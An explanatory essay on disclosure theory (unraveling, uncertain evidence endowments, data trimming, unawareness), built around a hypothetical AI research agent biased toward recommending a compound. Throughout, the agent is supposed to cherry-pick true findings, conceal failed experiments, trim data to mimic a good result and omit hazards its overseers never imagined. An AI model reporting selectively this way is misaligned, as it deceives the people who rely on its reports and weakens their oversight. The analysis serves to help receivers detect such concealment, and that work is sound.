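# Why skeptical inference fails when an advisor knows more than the receiver can imagine

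## How an advisor's silence becomes evidence

Disclosure theory is the part of economics that studies what an informed party will reveal when it can hide facts but cannot invent them. Economists developed it for salesmen, warranties and regulated firms. Its main result is that a buyer who asks why a seller has left something out can often work out the answer, so a seller who expects buyers to ask has little to gain from leaving anything out. This result depends on the buyer knowing what the seller could have left out, which is easy with a box of apples but hard when the informed party has found kinds of facts that nobody on the other side has thought of. An AI system that did research well beyond the expertise of the people it advises could be such a party.

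Suppose a research agent, an AI system that plans and runs experiments, recommends a compound to a drug company. It reports ten findings, all true and favorable, and nothing else. Suppose also that the agent is biased towards a yes, perhaps because its training rewarded recommendations that people accepted. The company has to decide how much the findings should change its view.

The agent is the *advisor*, the informed party who chooses what to show (economists usually say "sender"). The company is the *receiver*, the less informed party who acts on what it sees. The ten findings are *hard evidence* because the company can check any finding it receives, so the agent can withhold findings but cannot fake them. Everything the agent has, including what it keeps back, is its *evidence endowment*. If the agent picked these ten because they favor the compound, it engaged in *selective disclosure*,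 or cherry-picking. The company will not catch this by only checking the findings for errors, because there are none.

### The same ten findings, read two ways

The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is how many times more probable the observation is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that a compound that works gives a favorable result in 80% of assays, that one that does not work gives a favorable result in 40%, and that the assays are independent. One favorable result then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and ten together have a ratio of 2^10, or 1,024. Those ten results would raise a company's estimate of the probability that the compound works from 1% to about 91%.

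That is the right answer if the agent ran ten assays. But if the company knows that the agent ran twenty, it can take the ten missing results to be unfavorable, because the agent would have shown any that helped its case. An unfavorable result has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.6, or one third. The full record of twenty therefore has a ratio of 2^10 × (1/3)^10, or about 1/58, and the company's credence drops from 1% to below 0.02%. The ten reported findings are still true, but the company should now think worse of the compound than it did before the agent spoke. With these figures, seven missing results would be enough to lower its credence below 1%.

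This way of reading a report is called *skeptical inference*. The receiver treats what the advisor did not show as a sign that it would have hurt the advisor's case. The inference applies beyond assays. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) defines one observation as more favorable than another if it leaves the receiver with a higher estimate of quality, whatever the receiver believed beforehand. It proves that this happens exactly when the observation's likelihood ratio is larger for every comparison of a higher quality with a lower one. News is neutral when it is equally probable at every quality. Silence is therefore neutral only if advisors with good products and advisors with bad products are equally likely to keep silent, which is not the case when advisors choose what to show.

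### Why silence collapses from the top down

When an assay can only come out good or bad, a buyer can infer almost immediately that silence means a bad result. The outcome is less obvious for products of middling quality, whose sellers might hope that a buyer who hears nothing will assume the quality is average.

Let quality be 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally probable. The advisor knows the quality and can prove it at no cost, or it can say nothing. The receiver pays the quality it expects, and the advisor wants the highest price it can get. Start with a trusting receiver who draws no conclusion from silence and pays the average, 2.5. An advisor with quality 4 will not accept that, since proof would bring it 4. Once it speaks up, silence can only mean 1, 2 or 3, and a receiver who notices this pays 2. The price keeps falling in the same way:

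| Qualities still silent | Price of silence | Who gains most by proving its quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody |

(An advisor with quality 3 would already gain by speaking in the first row. Letting both leave at once gives the same result in fewer steps.) At the bottom, silence means quality 1, and the receiver pays 1. Economists call this process *unraveling*. Skeptical inference pushes every type of advisor except the worst to reveal everything, and the worst type's silence is just as revealing. This happens whatever the starting proportions, because the average quality of any mixed group is below that of its best member, who therefore gains by speaking.

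*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) appeared in the same year as Milgrom's version of the argument, and each author credited the other in a footnote. Grossman was interested in whether buyers need laws that compel disclosure as well as laws against lying. Some people argued that they do, because sellers hide facts that would cost them nothing to disclose. He considered what looks like the hardest case, a monopolist who deals with each customer only once, and found that even this seller cannot mislead rational buyers.

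Grossman illustrates this with a seller of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of the box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may print an exact number, something vague or nothing, but he may not lie. If the label reads "at least six", the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by claiming at least seven. If there is no label, the box is empty. Grossman stresses that buyers need no track record to reach these conclusions. They look only at what the seller would have gained by saying more. A company dealing with a new research agent could reason the same way on the first day.

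Milgrom gave a shorter argument for full disclosure that does not go through the qualities one at a time. An advisor who can always prove its product's exact quality will never accept a price below it, so in equilibrium no advisor gets less than its product is worth. A rational receiver's estimates are right on average, so the average price must equal the average quality, which is 2.5 in the example above. No advisor can then get more than its product is worth, because that would push the average price above the average quality.

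Milgrom also noticed that the result fails in an equilibrium where the buyer ignores whatever the salesman tells him and the salesman, knowing this, tells him nothing useful. He excluded it by using sequential equilibrium, a stricter solution concept that requires the buyer to form a view about any report he might receive and act on that view in his own interest. The result therefore assumes that the buyer takes reports into account, as well as being skeptical.

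### Ranges, and a receiver who assumes the worst

Advisors can usually offer partial proof, for instance that a compound "meets or exceeds" a standard of potency, rather than only full proof or silence. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, proved the version of the result that covers this, and Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2011), in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games*, restate it compactly. A seller knows which of several qualities her product has, and the buyer knows only the probability of each. The buyer's ideal quantity to purchase rises with quality, while the seller always wants to sell more. Before the sale, she may give the buyer a certificate proving that the quality lies in some range, which must contain the true quality.

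The game has a unique sequential equilibrium, in which the buyer assumes that the true quality is the lowest in the certified range and purchases the ideal quantity for that quality. The assumption is always correct, because the seller always certifies a range whose lowest quality is the true one. The top of the range has no effect. With the four qualities above, a certificate of "between 2 and 4" gets the same response as a certificate of "exactly 2", and only a seller with quality 2 would offer either.

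Heifetz and colleagues derive the same outcome from assumptions about how the two parties reason. A seller with the best quality certifies it exactly, because that guarantees her the largest sale, while a wider range would leave the buyer free to suspect something worse. The buyer can work this out, so he rules out the best quality whenever a certified range extends below it. The seller with the next-best quality then has the same reason to certify exactly, and so on down to the lowest quality. Each level takes one round of reasoning by the buyer and one by the seller. The argument requires a certificate that proves each quality exactly, but not one for every possible range.

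Full revelation depends on the seller being cautious. Heifetz and colleagues point out that it no longer follows under a weaker standard of rationality, which lets each side be certain about which of the other's reasonable strategies it will meet. A buyer who sees a range might then optimistically assume the highest quality in it, and a seller who was sure of meeting such a buyer could safely be vague. The seller with the best product is exact because she cannot rule out a buyer who assumes low quality. In practice, this means the advisor has to expect the receiver to be skeptical. A drug company that is privately suspicious but habitually approves vague reports will go on getting them.

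Skepticism also helps where full disclosure is impossible. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of a salesman's findings, fewer than the salesman has. In equilibrium the salesman cherry-picks, reporting the most favorable findings he can fit in. The buyer assumes that every finding he did not see is no better than the weakest one he did see. He never learns exactly how bad the rest are, but the selection does not fool him. Likewise, if the company in the running example has time for ten findings and knows that the agent has forty, it can use the ten mainly to put an upper limit on how favorable the other thirty are.

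### What the inference takes for granted

Milgrom named situations like these "persuasion games," which *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) defines as games in which sellers provide verifiable information to buyers to influence their actions. In such games, the receiver ends up knowing everything relevant that the advisor knows, but this result rests on five premises, some more fragile than others.

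The argument assumes that the advisor cannot fake evidence. If it could, an advisor with quality 1 would produce the proof of quality 4, and the proof would be worthless. Grossman thought that markets could often enforce this premise by themselves. Where checking is free after the sale, he expected honest sellers to guarantee their statements and buyers to treat a statement without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. The premise can also be relaxed somewhat. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé 2026) studies an advisor who gathers information in secret and can misreport what she finds, within limits. The receiver in that model is still maximally skeptical and still learns everything the advisor discovered. For the research agent, the premise roughly means that the company can rerun the assays.

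Skeptical inference assumes that a good advisor can prove that it is good. Suppose that in the four-quality example advisors can prove qualities 1, 2 and 3 but not 4. The advisor with quality 3 will speak up, but the one with quality 4 has to stay silent, and those with qualities 1 and 2 will stay silent too. Silence is then worth the average of 1, 2 and 4, about 2.33, so the best product sells for less than the second-best one. The cost of a proof can also keep good advisors silent. If 97% of products have quality 4 and the other three qualities have 1% each, silence is worth 3.94 to begin with, so no advisor gains by paying 0.10 for a proof.

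Grossman's example of a claim that is hard to prove is a doctor who would have to give a patient something like four years of medical school before the patient could appreciate his contribution to the study of ulcers. An agent is in much the same position if its best argument for a compound takes a specialist months to follow. Grossman's remedy is a warranty on the outcome, such as a payment if the car breaks down, which lets a seller vouch for quality he cannot demonstrate. A warranty works only if both sides can later see whether the thing failed.

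Skeptical inference assumes that the receiver knows which way the advisor leans. Suppose instead that the company thinks the advisor is equally likely to want its compound accepted or rejected, and that the advisor can either prove the compound's quality exactly or say nothing. Then there is an equilibrium in which the company still pays 2.5 when the advisor is silent. An advisor that wants the compound accepted aims for a high price and keeps quiet about qualities 1 and 2, while one that wants it rejected aims for a low price and keeps quiet about 3 and 4. The average quality across all silent advisors is therefore 2.5, so the company learns nothing about average quality from silence, even though every silent advisor is hiding something. The assumption that the receiver knows the advisor's leaning is easy to grant for a salesman on commission, but harder to grant for an AI system, whose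 leanings come from a training process that its developers only partly understand.

Skeptical inference assumes that the receiver knows the advisor has the evidence. Buyers can conclude that an unlabeled box is empty because they know the seller has counted the apples. If he might not have counted, an unlabeled box could be full. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested that a more realistic model would let the number of the salesman's findings vary in a way the buyer cannot check, but he left that model to others. The calculation with twenty assays relied on the same premise, since the company knew there were twenty. Disclosure games with an unknown amount of evidence test this premise, because an advisor in these games may be silent simply for lack of evidence.

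In all of these models, the receiver knows what kinds of evidence could exist and starts with a complete list of the possible qualities and a probability for each. Grossman's buyers know that the box holds between zero and 100 apples, and when the seller is silent, they infer the lowest number. The drug company can notice that the agent's report contains no toxicity data because the company already knows that compounds can be toxic. If a compound can fail in a way that the company has no concept of, the company will not notice that the report leaves this out.

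Milgrom and Roberts say in the abstract of their 1986 paper that one interested party may be enough to bring out all the relevant information if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated, knows what the party wants, and is "well informed about the relevant variables". They add that without such a decision-maker, even competition among several advisors is not generally sufficient, though strongly opposed interests can make up for some of what the decision-maker lacks. Heifetz and colleagues test the premise that the decision-maker is well informed, using the theory of unawareness, which models people who do not have a possibility in mind at all. They show that full revelation can fail when a buyer is unaware of one dimension of quality.

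## Discounting when the amount of evidence is unknown

If a drug company hears nothing about a compound's effect on the liver, its agent may have gotten a bad result or may never have run the test. Grossman's buyers do not have this problem because they know that the seller has counted his apples. When the receiver is unsure whether the advisor has any evidence, unraveling stops partway, and some advisors with bad news can safely keep quiet. The receiver can still discount silence by the right amount, but only if it knows roughly how likely the advisor is to hold the evidence or, where there are many facts, how many exist.

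### An advisor who may have nothing to show

Dye introduced the standard model of this problem in 1985. The advisor may have proof of the state of the world, which it can show or withhold. If it has no proof, it can only stay silent, and it cannot prove that it has none. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman 2025), a survey of the theory, describes this as the most widely used way of relaxing the assumption that advisors can prove everything they know.

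Let the state be the quality of a compound, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and let the advisor have proof of it with probability p, whatever the quality. As before, the receiver pays the quality it expects and the advisor wants the highest price. If silence fetches a price t, an advisor with proof of a quality above t will show it, and an advisor with proof of a lower quality will hide it. The silent advisors are therefore a mixture. Those with no proof make up a fraction 1 − p of all advisors, and their average quality is 1/2. Those hiding a quality below t make up a fraction pt, and their average quality is t/2. A rational receiver pays the average quality of the whole mixture, so

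t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0. Write s for the square root of 1 − p. The positive solution is t = (s − s²)/p, and because p = 1 − s² = (1 − s)(1 + s), this simplifies to

t = s/(1 + s)

The overall probability that the advisor is silent is also s, and the share of silent advisors who are hiding something is 1 − s.

| Probability p that the advisor has proof | Price of silence t | How often the advisor is silent | Share of silent advisors who are hiding something |
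|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As p approaches 1, the price after silence falls to zero and the model reduces to Grossman's box-of-apples example. As p approaches 0, the price rises to 1/2 and silence carries no information.

Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, corrected Dye's analysis and derived the equilibrium condition for any distribution of states. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, restate it in a form that makes the economics easier to see. For the example above, it reads

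(1 − p)(1/2 − t) = pt × t/2

The left side is the total amount by which the price of silence underpays advisors who have no proof, and the right side is the total amount by which it overpays advisors who are hiding something. The two are equal, so the advisors who conceal gain exactly what the advisors with no proof lose. When p is 0.9, an advisor with no proof gets 0.24 for a compound worth 0.5 on average. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that the condition has exactly one solution for any distribution of states, so the receiver never has to choose between several consistent readings of silence.

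The equilibrium value of silence, t, is also the lowest value silence can have under any cutoff the advisor might use, a result Bertomeu and colleagues call the minimum principle. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) separates two effects of raising the cutoff below which the advisor hides results. Silence becomes more likely to be concealment, which lowers its value, but the hidden results are also better on average, which raises it. The second effect outweighs the first once the cutoff is above t. A receiver who has the right p and values silence at t will therefore not overvalue it on average, even if the advisor hides results according to a quite different rule.

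Concealment can also come to light later. Jung and Kwon consider investors who learn bad news independently, after which the manager releases information showing that things are not as bad as they feared. Suppose p = 0.5 and the manager can prove a state of 0.3 but stays silent because the price is 0.41 if he discloses nothing. Investors then learn from another source that the state is below 0.5. The price if he stays silent falls by half, to about 0.21, so he now gets a higher price by proving 0.3. Unless he obtained the proof in the meantime, his disclosure reveals that he had been withholding it.

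Real firms do not follow the threshold rule this neatly. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted a broader model to managers' earnings forecasts and found that a substantial number of them were negative surprises. They explain this with disclosure costs that vary from firm to firm and that only the manager knows. Dye's model is the special case where the cost is either zero or infinite, since an advisor with no proof behaves just like one who has proof but faces an infinite cost of disclosing it.

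### What a wrong belief about p costs

Suppose the company is used to human consultants who had run the relevant test about half the time. It carries this belief over to a research agent, sets p at 0.5 and pays 0.41 for silence. In fact the agent has the result 99% of the time. Knowing what the company will pay, it hides everything below 0.41. The average quality of the compounds on which it is silent is

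(0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.414 × 0.207) / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.414) ≈ 0.21

So the company pays 0.41 for compounds worth 0.21 in 42% of cases. It also sees fewer results. Had it believed the right number, it would have paid only 0.09 for silence, and the agent would have revealed every result between 0.09 and 0.41 that it now hides. The company does treat silence as bad news, but its penalty is too small, and nothing in the agent's reports looks wrong. Because the company expected silence 71% of the time and gets it 42% of the time, the agent will seem unusually forthcoming, at least until a long enough track record shows how the compounds it stayed silent about turned out.

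Assuming a high p is not a safe default. If the company believes p is 0.99 and the truth is 0.5, it pays 0.09 for a compound when the advisor is silent, although such compounds have an average quality of 0.46. This error of 0.37 is larger than the error of 0.20 in the other direction. Advisors who had nothing to show bear almost all of it, but the company would also bear some if it turned down good compounds because nobody had run a test.

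Being able to hide failures also affects what an advisor chooses to investigate. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a model they published in 2018, in which a manager chooses between a project that is certain to be worth 4 and a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 6 or 0. The manager cares only about the stock price before the outcome becomes public, and may or may not have proof of the outcome by then. If investors expect the safe project, they value the firm at 4 when the manager discloses nothing. A manager who secretly takes the gamble can then disclose a 6 and stay silent about a 0, so the stock price is never lower than with the safe project and is sometimes higher. Investors who understand this can't keep expecting the safe project. If the manager obtains proof less than half the time, the manager takes the gamble and investors expect it, even though it is worth only 3 on average.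 The survey reports that, across all possible menus of projects, this kind of distortion can destroy up to almost half of the firm's best attainable value. An agent whose reports omit failed experiments has a similar reason to prefer long shots.

### Several facts, each of which may be missing

Shin's *Disclosures and Asset Returns* (2003) extends the idea to a firm with many projects, building on his 1994 model. Each project succeeds or fails independently. On every date the manager has a fixed chance of getting proof of a given project's outcome, and investors know this chance. In equilibrium, the manager discloses each success as soon as he can and never discloses a failure. Economists call this a sanitization strategy.

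Investors can correct for the manager's silence project by project. Let each project succeed with probability 1/2, and let proof arrive with probability 1/2 on each date. After one date with no news, the probability that the project succeeded but proof has not arrived is 1/4, and the probability that it failed, which would produce no news in any case, is 1/2. The probability of success given silence is therefore 1/3. After two silent dates it is 1/5, and after three it is 1/9. A success that the manager reveals late raises the stock price by more than an early one, because investors had come to expect a failure. If the law forced the manager to disclose everything, silence would only mean that no proof had arrived, and timing would not matter. Shin discusses stock market evidence that, according to the survey, fits strategic disclosure better.

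Investors can make this correction because they know how many projects the firm has and how fast proof arrives. A company whose research agent designs its own experiments doesn't know either number.

### Ten favorable facts

Suppose that each fact about a compound is favorable with probability 0.6 if the compound is good and 0.4 if it is bad, independently of the others. The agent can report at most ten facts, and reports ten favorable ones. If only ten facts exist, the agent has shown everything, and the likelihood ratio is (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58. A company that initially gave the compound even odds of being good would now be 98% confident that it is.

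If twenty facts exist, the agent can fill its ten-fact report with favorable ones whenever at least ten came out favorable. The company cannot assume the other ten are unfavorable, as it could in the earlier example with twenty assays, because the report only has room for ten. The company learns only that at least ten facts were favorable. This happens 87% of the time for a good compound and 24% of the time for a bad one, a ratio of about 3.6. With a hundred facts, both compounds will almost certainly have ten favorable ones, so the company learns almost nothing from the report.

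| Facts that exist | Chance of filling the report, good compound | Chance of filling the report, bad compound | Likelihood ratio | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.01% | 58 | 98% |
| 15 | 40% | 3.4% | 12 | 92% |
| 20 | 87% | 24% | 3.6 | 78% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 82% | 1.2 | 55% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.0 | 50% |

The report contains the same facts in every row, and all of them would pass a check. The rows differ in how many facts the company cannot see.

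If the company is unsure of the total, it has to weigh these cases against each other, and the result is less forgiving than one might expect. Say the company is 99% sure that only ten facts exist and gives a 1% chance to a hundred. It might seem that a doubt this small could be ignored and that the ratio should be close to 58. The correct figure is

(0.99 × 0.00605 + 0.01 × 1) / (0.99 × 0.000105 + 0.01 × 1) ≈ 1.6

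An agent with only ten facts will rarely find all ten favorable, even if the compound is good, whereas an agent with a hundred can almost always find ten favorable ones to report. A report of ten favorable facts is therefore strong evidence that the agent has many more, and it can make what began as a small suspicion the company's leading explanation. If the company thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the agent has a hundred facts, the likelihood ratio in favor of a good compound is 6.4. If it thinks the chance is one in ten thousand, the ratio is 30. So the company can't calculate a discount without a belief about the total number of facts, and the discount depends heavily on the small probability it gives to a large total, which is the part of that belief it can least justify.

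### Data that look complete

An advisor with enough data can hide this kind of selection from a company that inspects the report. Ten favorable facts out of ten would look too good for a compound whose facts should be favorable 60% of the time, but the advisor can report a more plausible mix. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) models an advisor who has a very large dataset and can drop any observations but not alter them, and a receiver who does not know how much data there was. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, an advisor in a bad state drops observations until the rest have the same proportions as a complete dataset from a better state.

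With the figures above, an agent that ran a hundred tests on a bad compound would have about 40 favorable and 60 unfavorable results. If it deletes 33 of the unfavorable ones, about 60% of the remaining 67 are favorable, as they would be for a good compound. The only drawback for the agent is a smaller dataset. To imitate a given number of results from a good compound, it needs 1.5 times as many from a bad one. Gao calls this number the distinguishability factor and shows that it equals the highest likelihood ratio of any single outcome, here 0.6/0.4.

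One of Gao's examples has the same factor. The receiver starts with even odds between a high and a low state, and thinks the advisor most likely holds about half the maximum possible amount of data, with larger and smaller amounts steadily less likely. Every report has the proportions of the high state, so reports differ only in size. A report with more than two thirds of the maximum proves the high state, because no advisor in the low state could have that much left after trimming. A report with half the maximum leaves the receiver 57% confident in the high state. With less than a third, confidence drops to 31%, below the initial 50%, even though the data look just like what the high state would produce.

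This hurts advisors who have good news but little data, since they show everything and the receiver doubts them anyway, and it benefits advisors with bad news and a lot of data. Gao finds more imitation when the receiver is more uncertain about the size of the dataset, and none when the receiver knows the size. Gao also notes that an outside observer who sees only the published data, and has no prior idea of how much data the advisor ought to have, could not tell whether anyone had dropped observations. Economists and statisticians have developed corrections for selective reporting, but the ones Gao cites deal with selection that follows a fixed rule, and an advisor who adapts to the receiver is harder to correct for.

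### Expecting more evidence

In the examples so far, the receiver trusts a given report less if it thinks the advisor has more to hide. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, proves a general version that covers evidence of almost any structure. It rests on a definition of what it means to expect more evidence. Let t and t′ be two possible evidence endowments such that an advisor holding t could pass for one holding t′ by leaving something out. Belief f expects more evidence than belief g if, for every such pair,

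f(t)/f(t′) ≥ g(t)/g(t′)

A receiver with belief f puts relatively more probability on the advisor being able to conceal evidence than a receiver with belief g does. Rappoport shows that, in the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, an advisor facing belief f never gets a better response than one facing belief g, whatever the advisor's evidence and the receiver's preferences. Conversely, if f and g give positive probability to the same endowments, and the advisor does at least as well against g for every possible set of receiver preferences, then a receiver with belief f expects more evidence. Raising p in Dye's model has this effect.

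Rappoport connects the theorem to what lawyers call the "CSI effect". Research from 2009 found that jurors who know more about forensics are less likely to convict on the same evidence, presumably because they notice which tests the prosecutor has not mentioned. A prosecutor would therefore prefer jurors who expect little from forensic science. By the same logic, a biased research agent would do best with a company that underestimates how much the agent can find out.

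The theorem is not obvious, because concealed evidence is not always bad. In one of Rappoport's examples, a prosecutor may have a witness who saw the defendant at the crime scene at 8 a.m. and may have another who saw him commit the crime there at 11 a.m. One sighting helps the case, but two contradictory ones get it thrown out. A prosecutor with a single sighting gains nothing by showing it, because the jury would suspect that he is hiding the other. If the jury expects more evidence, some probability shifts from no witness to one, which makes a silent prosecutor's case look stronger, and some shifts from one witness to two, which makes it look weaker. Rappoport proves that the net effect can never favor the prosecutor.

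Expecting the advisor to hold more facts on average does not guarantee that the receiver will be more skeptical. Suppose the receiver used to think that the advisor held no facts, one fact or two facts with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and now thinks the probabilities are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The expected number of facts has risen from 0.9 to 1.1. But holding exactly one fact has become less likely relative to holding none, so a receiver who mainly worries about a single hidden fact may now be less skeptical of silence. Skepticism is guaranteed to increase if each larger number of facts becomes more likely relative to each smaller one. Hearing that a new agent "runs more experiments" is therefore not quite enough for a company to know how to adjust its reading of every report.

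Under the theorem, a company is less skeptical of any given report if it thinks the agent is more likely to be an honest type, one that always shows everything, so an advisor has good reason to encourage that belief. A company could also ask for interim reports while the agent is still collecting evidence. Rappoport finds that this can never help the receiver if the final evidence reveals the sequence of investigations behind it, as when test results for a prototype show that someone must have built the prototype. If the evidence does not reveal that sequence, some receivers gain from asking early.

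Experiments suggest that people reason less well than the receiver described so far. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), senders chose verifiable facts from a larger pool, and the results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, read these findings as support for the view that receivers correct for selection, but not enough. Another laboratory study, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, compared senders who could disclose one attribute with senders who could disclose two. Those with two revealed more unfavorable information because they expected receivers to become suspicious of whatever was missing, but receivers did not become more suspicious. If people don't adjust when the number of attributes goes from one to two, they seem unlikely to correct for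 twenty or a hundred facts without doing the calculation explicitly.

### A total with no upper limit

Jiang (2022), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, considers a receiver who knows no upper limit on how much evidence the advisor has. For example, new hedge funds often trade with internal money for an incubation period before they open to outside investors, who do not know when this period began. The manager can leave out the early weeks and start the record at whichever date looks best. However long a record he shows, the true one could be longer, so the investors' suspicion never fully goes away. Jiang thinks the same is true of firms, which could always have disclosed another metric.

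A report can still be informative when the number of facts has no upper limit. In the compound example, suppose the company is sure that ten facts exist and thinks each further fact exists with probability 0.9, provided the one before it does. Any total above ten is possible, but very large totals are very unlikely, and the company expects 19 facts. If the report has room for ten facts and all ten are favorable, the likelihood ratio is about 2.1. With room for a hundred, all favorable, it is about 1,800. Each favorable fact multiplies the odds by 1.08 instead of 1.5, so the agent needs many more of them, but it can eventually persuade the company.

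A different belief, also without a ceiling, gives a much worse result. Suppose the company thinks the probability that at least n facts exist is 9/(n − 1), for every n from ten upwards. This leaves a 9% chance of more than a hundred facts and a 0.9% chance of more than a thousand, which does not seem unreasonable for an automated laboratory. The probability that the agent can fill a report of k facts with favorable ones is then 9/(k − 1) times the probability that any single fact is favorable. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, whether the report contains ten favorable facts, a hundred or a thousand. The whole report is only as strong as the evidence from one favorable fact that the company had drawn at random. If the company refuses to put any probabilities on the total and assumes the worst case, it has to assume a pool so large that favorable facts provide no evidence,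 and an honest agent with a good compound and ten good results cannot persuade it.

It is hard to see how a company could know which of these beliefs is right for an agent that chooses its own tests. Records of computing time or materials used would help, since they put an upper bound on how many experiments the agent could have run.

Restricting how the advisor can omit evidence also makes the total amount matter less. Jiang's fund manager can cut the beginning of his record, but he cannot remove a bad week from the middle. In equilibrium, he sometimes keeps poor early weeks that he could have cut, because managers with shorter histories cannot match a longer record. To see how the restriction affects the likelihood ratio, suppose a sound fund has a high return in any week with probability 0.6 and an unsound one with probability 0.4, and an investor asks for an unbroken record up to the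 present with ten more high weeks than low ones. A high week multiplies the odds that the fund is sound by 1.5 and a low week divides them by 1.5, so any record that just meets the standard has a ratio of 1.5^10, or about 58, whatever its length. Each shortest record that meets the standard is therefore 58 times as probable for a sound fund as for an unsound one, so a sound fund is also 58 times as likely to meet the standard at all, whether the manager has twenty weeks to choose from or two thousand. Even with an endless history, an unsound fund would meet it less than 2% of the time.

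Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a related effect of ordering that Fishman and Hagerty found in 1990. A seller has time to prove only one of a product's attributes. If she and the buyer both expect her to prove the first good one on an agreed list, proving the fourth also reveals that the first three are bad.

A company could apply this to a research agent by requiring a continuous log of experiments up to the present instead of ten selected findings. The agent must then be unable to run experiments off the log or delete entries from it, which depends more on the company's infrastructure than on its ability to draw inferences. The company also has to define good and bad results in advance. An investor can do that for weekly returns, and a company can do it for toxicity or potency, but not for a kind of result it does not know exists.

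## Not knowing a fact and not having the idea of it

A company can ask its agent to log only the kinds of results that the company has thought of. Suppose that patients who take the compound exhale a by-product that harms people who sleep in the same room. (This hazard, like the compound, is fictional.) The company tests drugs for their effects on patients, and nobody there has ever considered that a drug might harm a patient's spouse through the air. If the agent discovers the hazard and leaves it out of its report, the company won't know about it and won't think to ask.

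Economists call not having the idea of a possibility *unawareness*. Schipper's *Unawareness* (2014) describes it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information, and adds it to the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and ambiguity. Under risk, a person can list the relevant possibilities and give each a probability. Under ambiguity, she can list them but has difficulty assigning them probabilities. Both are forms of *uncertainty*, because she has each possibility in mind without knowing whether it holds. Under unawareness, some possibilities are missing from her list, so she gives them no probability at all.

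Unawareness is symmetric. Someone who has never thought of the breath hazard has not thought of its absence either. Most formal models also treat unawareness as all or nothing, so a person cannot be slightly aware of something. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a doctor who was unaware of AIDS fifty years earlier, meaning that she did not foresee such a disease. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know. Hearing the name would therefore have ended her unawareness, even without an explanation.

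### Four conditions that resemble it

Being unaware of a hazard is different from giving it a very low probability, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the company has thought of the breath hazard and gives it a chance of one in a thousand. It also believes that the agent tests for the hazard 90% of the time and would report a clean result. If the hazard exists, the agent is always silent, because it either has no result or hides a bad one. If the hazard does not exist, the agent is silent 10% of the time. Silence is therefore 10 times as likely if the hazard exists, so it raises the company's estimate to about 1%. Silence cannot have this effect on an unaware company, because that company has no estimate to raise.

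Probability zero comes closer to not having the idea, since ten times zero is still zero. In *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, Schipper shows that a person's choices could reveal whether she is unaware of an event or gives it probability zero. Suppose the buyer of a firm chooses among three contracts that differ only in how they treat a possible lawsuit. Under the first, she bears the cost. Under the second, the seller bears it. Under the third, the seller bears it, but she pays him extra if there is no lawsuit. A buyer who is certain there will be no lawsuit does not care who would bear the cost, but she dislikes the third contract because she expects to pay extra. A buyer who is certain there will be a lawsuit rejects the first. Only a buyer who is not thinking about lawsuits at all is indifferent among the three, because a buyer who was thinking about them would have to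 give probability zero to both a lawsuit and its absence, which is impossible.

This test works only if the buyer misses the relevant clauses. If reading the contracts makes her think of lawsuits, the test removes the unawareness it is meant to detect, and Schipper acknowledges that choices then reveal very little. He also grants that an analyst could predict an unaware person's choices by assigning probability zero to everything she is not considering. But those zeros are part of the analyst's model, not beliefs the person holds.

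Miscounting facts of a known kind is also different from not having the idea of a kind. A company that thinks its agent ran ten potency assays, when it ran a hundred, will give ten favorable results far too much weight. But it can correct this by asking how many potency assays the agent ran. If the company has the right count for every kind of test it can name, but the agent has also tested patients' breath, which the company has not thought of, no question about potency or toxicity assays will uncover the mistake.

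People can also fail to work out the consequences of what they know. Dekel and colleagues adapt an example in which Sherlock Holmes points out that a dog did not bark and a cat did not howl in the night. The dog would have barked at a human intruder and the cat would have howled at a canine one, so neither came. Watson hears the same silence and concludes nothing, although he knows about intruders, dogs and cats. He may simply not have thought it through. Economists try to distinguish such errors from unawareness. According to Schipper (2014), *Awareness*, people in economic models of unawareness are fully rational about everything they can conceive of, whereas computer scientists developed their models to cover limited reasoning more generally.

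The boundary between the two is not always clear. *Unawareness of Theorems* studies mistakes people make because they have not thought of a theorem, and separates these from numerical slips. For example, a chemist might know every measurement but have never thought of the law that connects them. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, note that experimental subjects often reason badly about things that could have happened but did not. They suggest that some of these subjects may be unaware of what the other player could have done, rather than irrational. One way to tell would be to mention the possibility. If the subject then reasons correctly, she had not thought of it, and if she still goes wrong, the problem is in her reasoning.

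### Why a single list of states cannot represent it

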